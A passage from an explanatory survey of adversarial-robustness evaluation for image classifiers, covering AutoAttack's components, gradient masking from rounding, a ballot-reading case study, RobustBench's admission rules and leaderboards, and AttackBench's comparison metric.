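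Athalye and colleagues had to study each defence and adapt an attack to it, which takes skill and time. Guidelines for evaluation existed by 2019, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong. They concluded that the field needed a test that works without being tuned to each defence.

### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

AutoAttack's first component is Auto-PGD, or APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The user chooses only the number of steps, N. Under an ℓ∞ budget, one update from the current image xₖ with step size η is

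z = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ)) ),

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ),

where L is the loss and Π returns the image to the allowed set. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line adds momentum by mixing three quarters of that step with a quarter of the previous change. Suppose a colour value rose by four levels in the last update and an ordinary step would now lower it by eight. It actually changes by 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 4 = −5 levels. Momentum damps the swings that large steps would otherwise cause.

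The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if progress has been poor. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval gives the attack time to explore the allowed set with large steps, and the frequent later checkpoints let it refine the best candidate it has found.

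At each checkpoint, either of two conditions is enough to halve the step:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

At the first checkpoint of a 100-step attack, for example, condition 1 halves the step size unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. Condition 2 detects searches that cycle. If the loss rises slightly on three steps, drops back on the fourth and then repeats the pattern, 75% of the steps succeed but the attack makes no progress.

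Each time the attack halves its step size, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far, because smaller steps can explore only a small neighbourhood. If all eight checkpoints led to a halving, the step size would shrink from 2ε to ε/128.

The schedule depends on N, so a longer attack behaves differently from the start: with 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint comes after 220 steps instead of 22. The loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher, whereas ordinary PGD gains little from extra steps. With the same number of steps and restarts, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models. It did worse mostly on models where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so badly that something close to a random search works better than following the gradient carefully.

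### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

A good step size is no use if the gradient is zero, and the cross-entropy loss can produce a zero gradient even without a defence designed to cause one. A classifier gives each class i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For an image whose correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

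and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ.

The gradient is thus a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every weight is close to 0.

Suppose a model with four classes gives logits of 10, 8, 4 and 2, where the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.879, 0.119, 0.002 and 0.0003, and the weight on the correct class is 0.879 − 1 = −0.121. The weights give the attack a clear direction. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives 1000, 800, 400 and 200. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the model's answer stays the same for every possible image. But the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the computer stores as zero because the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format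 is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. It also rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. Every weight in the sum is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

Scaling the logits makes the attack fail because of rounding. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, however small, so the scaling would hardly matter with exact arithmetic. With rounding, someone could multiply a network's logits by a large constant, leave all its answers unchanged, and report a much higher robust accuracy under PGD.

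Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy. With the logits at their original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work and gave a much lower robust accuracy. In their main test, which did not rescale the logits, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, which suggests near-perfect robustness. The same attack with a different loss reduced it to 41.16%.

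### The difference of logits ratio

That different loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to be unaffected by scaling. Let z₍₁₎ be the highest logit, z₍₂₎ the second highest and z₍₃₎ the third highest. Then

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. For logits 10, 8, 4 and 2, with the first class correct, the result is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = −1/3. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −(1000 − 800)/(1000 − 400), which is also −1/3. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the result either, because the constant cancels in both subtractions.

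The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model still classifies the image correctly, and becomes positive when another class has the highest logit. For example, if the attack changes the logits to 8, 10, 4 and 2, and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −(8 − 10)/(10 − 4) = +1/3. The sign therefore shows whether the attack has succeeded, which a cross-entropy value cannot do.

The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make it equal to the numerator for every correctly classified image. The loss would then always be −1, leaving no gradient for the attack to follow. With the third-highest logit, the attack can raise the loss by bringing the second-highest logit closer to the highest without bringing the third equally close. Closing the gap between the top two is also necessary to change the model's answer.

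An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of DLR. It doesn't use probabilities, so it avoids most of the rounding problem, but it grows with the logits, so an extreme scale could still cause problems. The two losses perform similarly on most models. With Auto-PGD, the average robust accuracy over the 43 models was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% for DLR. On individual models, the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than five points better.

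AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which pushes the image towards one particular wrong class t:

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 ).

The average of the third and fourth logits again prevents a constant loss, this time when t is the third-ranked class. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 999.

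Targeted attacks are useful even when any wrong answer would do, because an untargeted search tends to move towards whichever wrong class is closest at the time, while nine targeted searches each aim at a different one. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 models, in one case to 35.93% instead of 48.41%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one only five. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

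### FAB and Square Attack

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Auto-PGD with DLR are still closely related, because both use gradient ascent to increase a loss within a fixed budget. AutoAttack's other two components work differently.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer. FAB uses the gradients of the logits to estimate where the boundary between two classes lies, treating the boundary as flat near the current image. It then moves towards the boundary while trying to stay near the original image. A benchmark counts the attack as successful if the change fits within the budget.

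FAB is less sensitive to the scale of the logits than an attack on the cross-entropy loss, and a short calculation shows why. If the boundary between the correct class y and another class t really were flat, its ℓ∞ distance from the image would be

( z_y − z_t ) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_t‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Suppose the logits differ by 2 and the sum in the denominator is 100. The distance is 0.02, or about five pixel levels. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes this 200/10,000, which is still 0.02. FAB also works well on some models with other kinds of masked gradients, although it does need gradients.

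The original FAB computes a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that considers one wrong class at a time, again using nine target classes.

Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the model's scores. It never computes or estimates gradients, so shattered or vanishing gradients do not affect it. It runs a random search, changing a randomly placed square of the image at each step and keeping the change if the scores move closer to a wrong answer. The squares start large and shrink during the search. Square Attack is usually weaker than the white-box attacks on models with useful gradients, so it is mainly useful for detecting when the other three attacks have failed.

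The complete test has fixed settings for every model:

| Component | What it searches for | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | any wrong class within the budget | one run of 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | a chosen wrong class within the budget | nine targets, 100 steps each |
| FAB, targeted | the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | nine targets, 100 steps each |
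| Square Attack | any wrong class within the budget, using scores only | one run of 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under each of the four attacks. RobustBench later adopted this combination as its standard test.

### AutoAttack on published defences

Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models, using the same AutoAttack settings for all of them. They used the original networks where available and otherwise retrained the models with the original code. Robust accuracy was almost always lower than the published figure. The paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, but its detailed results for 49 deterministic models include only one. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of these models and more than 30 for eight. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, but this can hardly explain gaps that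 large.

For the one exception, AutoAttack left 52.84% accuracy, slightly above the 52.81% reported in the original paper. The original evaluation used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. A careful evaluation was therefore possible without AutoAttack, but few papers contained one.

The table below shows how the four components performed on six of the CIFAR-10 models. All figures are accuracy in per cent, at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

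| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Alternative training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Control of level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
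| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the adversarially trained model, the three white-box attacks agree to within half a percentage point, as expected when gradients are useful. On each of the other models, at least one attack fails badly. The second model looks almost completely robust under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but it has no robustness. FAB fails on every correctly classified image of the k-winners-take-all model, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. This makes the classifier's output jump as the image changes, so its gradients don't reliably show how to change the image to cause an error. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, does best on this model.

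Targeted DLR was the most reliable component. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any of the 49 models, while the largest shortfall was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. FAB was the strongest attack on five models, and Square Attack was the strongest or tied for strongest on all nine MNIST models. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was never the strongest. Croce and Hein kept it partly because it did best on randomised defences, where a successful attack has to lower the model's confidence rather than just barely cross the decision boundary. With some changes for randomness, AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy in all nine of their tests on such defences, and by more than ten points in seven of them.

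AutoAttack is strong mainly because when one or two of its attacks fail badly on a model, another usually works. Combining the attacks image by image added much less. Compared with the best single attack on each model, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 2.2 points on the 49 models without randomness and at most 3.8 points on the randomised defences.

AutoAttack's result can be checked against a proven bound for one MNIST defence, which was trained for certification and has a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack left it with 93.96%, so no attack could lower that figure by more than 0.64 points. This close match is weak evidence about models without certificates. AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all model with 18.50% accuracy, for example, but Square Attack left it with only 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when Croce and Hein used 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000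 queries and one run. AutoAttack's fixed settings spare the user from tuning but are too weak for some models. Croce and Hein therefore recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not call it the strongest possible attack.

### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

Most examples so far involve defences, but an ordinary model can also have useless gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The researchers imagined a dishonest printer who adds faint noise to empty bubbles so that a vote-counting machine reads them as marked. Their six models were common designs trained in the ordinary way, not the software of any real machine.

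Standard attacks often failed on these models. Mahmood and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. On ResNet-20, a residual network, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. On a small convolutional network, it was zero for all the marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients. Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe gradient masking in models without a defence.

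They worked through two similar-looking marks by hand and traced the problem to the rounding that Croce and Hein had described. For one mark, the residual network's logits were 49.218 and −48.582. This gives the second class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the range that 32-bit numbers can represent at full precision. The computer rounded it to zero, so the predicted probabilities became exactly 1 and 0 and the gradient became zero. For the other mark, the logits were 18.516 and −18.059. The second probability was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which the computer could store, so the gradient was not zero. The task is so easy that training had made the networks extremely confident. Starting from a random point does not always prevent this problem, because the gradient can also be zero after the first step.

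DLR, the natural remedy, needs at least three classes because its denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. AutoAttack's targeted version needs four. With only two classes, replacing the third logit with the second would make the loss constant, as explained above. Mahmood and colleagues therefore dropped the denominator and kept the difference between the two logits, which makes the loss essentially the same as Carlini and Wagner's. This loss lacks DLR's protection against scaling, but it was enough here because it bypasses the probabilities, where the rounding took place.

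The table below gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of three of the networks under Auto-PGD. All three were trained on a set that included ambiguous marks.

| Network | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20 | difference of logits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | cross-entropy | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
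| VGG-16 | difference of logits | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT | cross-entropy | 100 | 50.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| CaiT | difference of logits | 100 | 50.0 | 9.2 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the entire picture, so no working classifier can be robust to it. Accuracies of 64.4% and 45.3% at that budget therefore mean that the attack failed, and they match two of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. On CaiT, a transformer whose gradients remained useful, the choice of loss made almost no difference, so the modified loss fixes a particular fault rather than making the attack stronger in general.

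Even a small error in robust accuracy can matter when a classifier reads ballots. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a two-candidate race with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. Suppose every ballot has an altered bubble for the losing candidate and the machine misreads 10% of them. Some blank ballots become votes for that candidate. Some votes for the leader become invalid because the machine detects two marks and, the calculation assumes, 30% of the affected voters submit the ballot anyway. The result moves by about 2.5 points and the loser wins, even though the classifier has a robust accuracy of 90%. The attack is harder on printed ballots than this calculation assumes, because printing and scanning destroy much of the added noise. With perturbations of 16/255, the altered images fooled the small convolutional network every time in digital form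 but never after printing, while the linear classifier misread all of them in both forms.

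## How does RobustBench evaluate a defence?

AutoAttack needs no tuning, so one group can run it with the same settings on every defence. RobustBench is a public ranking built on this idea. It consists of seven leaderboards and the Model Zoo, a collection of ranked models that anyone can download. Four of the leaderboards use AutoAttack to score defences. A defence that makes AutoAttack fail could score well without being robust, so RobustBench restricts which models it accepts and publishes any stronger attack result that outsiders find.

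### From submission to score

A team that wants its defence ranked fills in a form on RobustBench's public code repository. Croce and colleagues require a publicly available paper or preprint describing the method. The team must also share the checkpoint, the file of the model's trained weights. It can keep the checkpoint private by emailing it to the organisers, but then the model appears on the leaderboard and not in the Model Zoo.

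The team that built the defence first tests its own model with a few lines of RobustBench's code. On CIFAR-10, the program measures clean accuracy on all 10,000 test images, then runs AutoAttack's four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The team adds details such as the architecture, any extra training data and the robust accuracy reported in its paper. In a sample record from the documentation, robust accuracy is 58% according to the paper and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

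The organisers then run AutoAttack on the checkpoint themselves. This can expose mistakes in the team's figures, but it repeats the same attacks, so it cannot find adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. If the team has not yet sent a checkpoint, the organisers may temporarily publish the team's own AutoAttack result, marked "unverified". They may remove the entry if the checkpoint never arrives.

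### Which defences may enter

RobustBench has three admission rules, which exclude designs that often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

**The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input.** A defence that rounds every colour value to one of a few levels, for example, has a zero gradient almost everywhere. Black-box attacks still work, but Croce and colleagues consider them weaker than gradient-based ones. BPDA can overcome the rounding, but it is hard to standardise because an attacker must adapt it to each defence. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

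**The model must be deterministic**, meaning that the same image always produces the same scores. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and averaging over many runs does not always solve the problem. It also changes the meaning of robust accuracy. Suppose a randomised model classifies an altered image correctly nine times out of ten. It would usually pass a single test, but an attacker who could submit the image ten times would have about a 65% chance of causing at least one error. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and help produce certificates, but they had no reliable standard test for it.

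**The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying.** Some defences solve a small optimisation problem for every image, for instance by searching for a cleaner version of it. A white-box attacker would need gradients through every step of the optimisation, which are very hard to compute or take a lot of computation. Evaluators usually have to design special loss functions for such defences by hand.

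These rules closely match the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues found. Thermometer encoding would fail the first rule, stochastic activation pruning the second and PixelDefend the third. However, the rules do not exclude every model with masked gradients. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes the model based on level sets, whose cross-entropy gradient was almost entirely zero because of rounding. AutoAttack's other losses still work on this model.

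Croce and colleagues limited the kinds of defence they accepted because they thought reliable, comparable scores mattered more than including every defence. Without these limits, they would have needed a time-consuming adaptive attack for each unusual defence, and the defence's score would have depended on how well someone had designed that attack.

One objection to the rules is that they favour adversarial training. This method changes only a network's weights, so an ordinary network trained this way meets all three rules, while many other defences are excluded. The leaderboards are therefore not evidence that adversarial training is better than the excluded methods. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules may bias the ranking, and promise to lift them if reliable standard tests for the excluded defences become available.

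RobustBench's rules are probably not the only reason adversarial training does well. Athalye and colleagues did not exclude unusual designs from their survey, and the two defences whose claims held up against their attacks both used adversarial training. But the survey covered only nine papers from 2018, so it is weak evidence about newer defences.

RobustBench has not relaxed any of the three rules so far. Its website repository still listed them all in November 2025, as did Croce and colleagues' software page in May 2026. According to the documentation, some defences outside the rules have provable guarantees, but they are not exempt. Certified models that meet the rules can enter, and one on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the lower and upper bounds on its robust accuracy are only 0.4 points apart. However, its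 clean accuracy is just 44.73%.

### The best known robust accuracy

Because AutoAttack is a fixed public test, researchers can try many designs and keep whichever scores best, even if the improvement comes from a weakness in the attack. RobustBench therefore accepts results from other attacks, including adaptive ones. It ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found, and shows this "best known" figure in a separate column.

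The table below shows four entries from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the ℓ∞ budget as of April 2026. All accuracies are percentages.

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known | Source of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, largest network | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 | Auto-PGD examples made on the network it was built from |
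| Fixing Data Augmentation, best entry | 92.23 | 66.58 | 66.56 | MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at several wrong classes |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 | Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

Of the 99 models on this leaderboard, 16 have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. For 11 of these, the difference is at most 0.13 points and arises because the original team used MultiTargeted alongside AutoAttack. For the other five, the difference ranges from 0.37 to 11.1 points.

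The column matters most for claims of a new record. *MeanSparse* (2024) proposed adding an operation to adversarially trained networks and reported record AutoAttack accuracies of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet. The best known figures are now 73.10%, 42.25% and 58.92%, slightly below the 73.71%, 42.66% and 59.56% of the same networks without the operation. On the two CIFAR datasets, the lower figures come from Auto-PGD with BPDA, which suggests that the operation had been hiding useful gradients. These results remove the evidence that the operation helped, but all the figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that it made the networks less robust. The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is MeanSparse's AutoAttack score.

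For the other 83 models, the two columns match. This may be because AutoAttack found nearly every adversarial example, or because nobody has submitted a stronger attack. The best known figure is the better estimate of any one model's robustness, but it can put a heavily studied defence at a disadvantage against one tested only with AutoAttack. The AutoAttack column is fairer in that respect, because every model is given the same test.

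Another column marks models trained on extra data, which usually improves both clean and robust accuracy. Images produced by generative models do not count as extra data, so the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model is unmarked even though it was trained on 300 million synthetic images. Their use is noted only under the paper's title.

### The reliability flag

Croce and colleagues also wanted to identify when AutoAttack's own result may be unreliable. The software gives a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level reached by the white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, this means Square Attack has broken more than 20 of the 10,000 images after all the white-box attacks failed on them.

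When a black-box attack succeeds where white-box attacks fail, it is a sign of masked gradients. The true robust accuracy may be much lower than AutoAttack's result, because Square Attack's random search is usually weaker than a working gradient search. Croce and colleagues added a warning about this after Square Attack fooled the k-winners-take-all model on more than 10% of the test images that the white-box attacks had left intact. They mark such models on the leaderboard, run further attacks themselves and invite others to do the same.

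In April 2026, two models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, k-winners-take-all and Stable Neural ODE, had this mark. They also had the two largest gaps between AutoAttack accuracy and best known accuracy, so the suspicion was justified in both cases. Another 32 models, mostly older, had the status "unknown", and the remaining 65 had no warning.

The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence. Neither of the two MeanSparse models on the leaderboard has one, although later attacks lowered their accuracy by 2.18 and 3.14 points. The warning depends on Square Attack succeeding on images where the white-box attacks fail. If a defence makes all four attacks fail on the same images, AutoAttack will overestimate its robustness without any warning.

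### The seven leaderboards

RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for each combination of dataset and threat model in the table below. The last two columns show how the number of Model Zoo entries, which include some undefended models, has grown since the 2021 version of the RobustBench paper.

| Dataset | Alterations | Limit | Zoo entries, 2021 | Zoo entries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 39 | 76 |
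| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 17 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | common corruptions | fixed set | 7 | 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 14 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | common corruptions | fixed set | 2 | 12 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 5 | 30 |
| ImageNet | common corruptions | fixed set | 5 | 12 |

Common corruptions are image changes that can occur without an attacker, such as fog, blur and camera noise. The ImageNet version comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019), which applied 75 of them to the dataset's images. They are often easy to see, unlike the small changes allowed on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 leaderboards. RobustBench averages the model's accuracy over every corruption type and severity level. Nobody searches for the most damaging change, so this "robust accuracy" is a direct measurement on a fixed set of images, not an upper bound.

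The two measures can give very different results for the same model. Croce and colleagues' documentation reports that an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy averages 73.46% on corrupted images. AutoAttack reduces the same network's accuracy to 0% at 8/255.

Averages can also hide a weakness to one type of corruption. Adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions, but in a test on 1,000 images with the heaviest level of fog, three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes were correct only 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network. RobustBench publishes separate CIFAR-10 results for each corruption and severity, so readers can check for such weaknesses.

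Even without an attacker, a model's rank can depend on how the test images are prepared. Until May 2022, RobustBench unnecessarily enlarged the corrupted ImageNet pictures and then cropped them back to their original size. Fixing this swapped the top two models. That month the organisers also added a second set of ImageNet corruptions, which uses the three-dimensional geometry of a scene to make effects such as fog and motion blur more realistic. The ranking still depends only on the older set, but results on the new one can help show whether a model has become too specialised to the older corruptions.

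The models have also become more varied. In 2021 every network in the Zoo was a residual network of some kind, whereas the ImageNet collection now includes several transformers. But the threat models have hardly changed. Croce and colleagues had suggested new leaderboards for changes to only a few pixels, for several norms at once, for corruptions chosen by an attacker and for types of change not used in training. None of these appears in the current documentation. AutoAttack is also still the standard test, although the organisers had said they would replace it if another tuning-free attack consistently did better with a similar amount of computation.

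Updates to RobustBench seem to have slowed. As of August 2025, its code had last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the ℓ∞ budget had no defence from a paper dated after 2024.

### The Model Zoo as a test bed for attacks

The Model Zoo lets researchers test new attacks on defences that RobustBench has already evaluated. Research teams often publish their models with different code, network definitions and ways of preparing images, so testing an attack on many of them used to take considerable work. RobustBench gives the models a common interface, and a researcher can download and load one with two lines of code. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, which serves as a baseline for the new attack.

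Before the Zoo existed, researchers often tested new attacks on only two defended models for each dataset, Mądry and colleagues' network and TRADES. So many people had attacked these models that some methods may have become specialised to them. On the leaderboard for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best attack led the second best by only 0.03 points. Such a small lead on one model is poor evidence that an attack will work better on others.

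The documentation includes a small example of such a comparison, which runs attacks on one defended model using the same 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 46 of them correctly before the attacks. PGD leaves 29 correct (58%), and two versions of Auto-PGD, run one after the other, leave 26 correct (52%). The difference comes from the attacks because the model and images are the same, but a difference of three images is too small to show that one method is better in general. A proper comparison would use many more images and models and give each attack the same computing budget, which the Zoo does not enforce.

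Attack research can also improve the defence leaderboards. For example, Melamed and colleagues' attack MALT lowered the best known accuracy of two models on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, from 42.67% to 42.66% and from 38.83% to 38.77%.

The Zoo is not a representative sample of defences, however. Some teams do not allow their models in it, and the organisers have yet to add others. It has 76 of the 99 models on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget. All 14 defences with a best known accuracy below 41% are missing, including k-winners-take-all, the model based on level sets and the one trained with Jacobian regularisation. These three are particularly useful for testing attacks because each made at least one of AutoAttack's components fail badly. An attack that does well on the Zoo has therefore succeeded mainly against adversarially trained networks, and may still fail on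 a defence that masks its gradients.

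## How are attacks compared with one another?

RobustBench's Model Zoo lets researchers test attacks on the same models, but it does not control how much computation an attack uses or check whether its code works properly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that limits computation and compares different implementations of the same attack. One attack scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in a public library.

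### Why published comparisons mislead

A paper that proposes a new attack usually includes a table in which the new attack beats older ones. These tables are hard to compare because researchers choose different models and measures. Some report the share of images that an attack breaks at one perturbation budget, such as 8/255. Others report the median size of the change needed to fool the model. A success rate at one budget doesn't measure success at other budgets, and a median can be small even when an attack often fails. For example, if an attack breaks 51 of 100 images with tiny changes and never breaks the other 49, the median change is still tiny.

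Limiting every attack to the same number of steps does not make a comparison fair, because the attacks can still use different amounts of computation. A PGD step takes a forward pass through the network to compute the class scores and a backward pass to compute the gradient. A hundred steps therefore take 200 passes, or 1,000 if the attack runs from five starting points. Some attacks also tune their own settings as they run. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, repeats its search with different penalties on the size of the change.

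The older attacks in such a table may also be rewritten versions from public libraries, and the people who rewrote them did not always check that they perform as well as the originals.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

PGD and Auto-PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which raise the loss as far as they can within a chosen ε. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, instead looks for the smallest change that makes the model's answer wrong:

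minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y.

AttackBench puts both kinds of attack on the same scale much as Dong and colleagues did, by searching for the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds. It runs each fixed-budget attack up to ten times per image. Under ℓ∞, it starts at 1/255, or one pixel level, and doubles the budget after each failure. If the attack fails at one, two and four levels and succeeds at eight, the smallest budget that works is between four and eight levels. Each of the six remaining runs halves this interval, narrowing it to a sixteenth of a level. If the attack succeeds at 1/255, AttackBench halves the budget until the attack fails and then searches in the same way.

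### AttackBench's five stages

AttackBench begins with nine target models, five trained on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 models are an undefended network, one with a certified defence, one with the k-winners-take-all defence, and two adversarially trained networks, one trained to resist unseen kinds of attack and the other trained with data augmentation. The ImageNet models are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks.

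In the second stage, AttackBench runs every attack with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which is enough for about 1,000 steps of PGD. It uses each attack's default settings with a few adjustments, such as shortening the very long runs of the Carlini–Wagner attack. A counter around the model records the passes, so nobody has to change the attack's code. Once an attack reaches the limit on an image, the counter returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no further progress. AttackBench keeps the smallest successful change to the image from the whole run, because many attacks return the last change they tried even if an earlier one was better.

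These runs produce a security evaluation curve for each attack and model. Like Dong and colleagues' curves, it shows how accuracy falls from its clean value as the budget grows. A more effective attack makes accuracy fall faster, which leaves a smaller area under the curve.

The third stage compares each curve with a reference curve. For every image, AttackBench takes the smallest successful change found by any of the attacks and builds the reference curve from these distances. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. Let A be the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* the area under the reference curve. The attack's local optimality on this model is

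ξ = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

An attack that never finds an adversarial example leaves an area of ρε₀ and scores 0, while one that matches the reference on every image scores 1.

Suppose a model classifies all four test images correctly, and the best-known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The attack under test finds changes of size 1, 3, 3 and 6. The reference curve reaches zero at a budget of 4, so ε₀ = 4.

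| Budget | Reference accuracy | Accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 to just below 1 | 100% | 100% |
| from 1 to just below 2 | 75% | 75% |
| from 2 to just below 3 | 50% | 75% |
| from 3 to just below 4 | 25% | 25% |

Each row covers a budget range of width 1, so the areas are A* = 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.5 and A = 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 2.75. Local optimality is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) = 1.25/1.5, or about 0.83. At a budget of 3, both the attack and the reference break three of the four images, so testing at that budget alone would show no difference between them.

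The same score can be calculated image by image, by adding up how far each distance falls below ε₀ and counting zero for any distance that does not. The reference total is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 and the attack total is 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 5, which again gives 5/6. One weakness of this measure is that the single hardest image sets ε₀. If the test set had a fifth image with a best-known distance of 100, and the attack matched it, ε₀ would rise to 100 and the totals to 390 and 387. The attack's score would rise from 0.83 to 0.99 although it did no better on the first four images.

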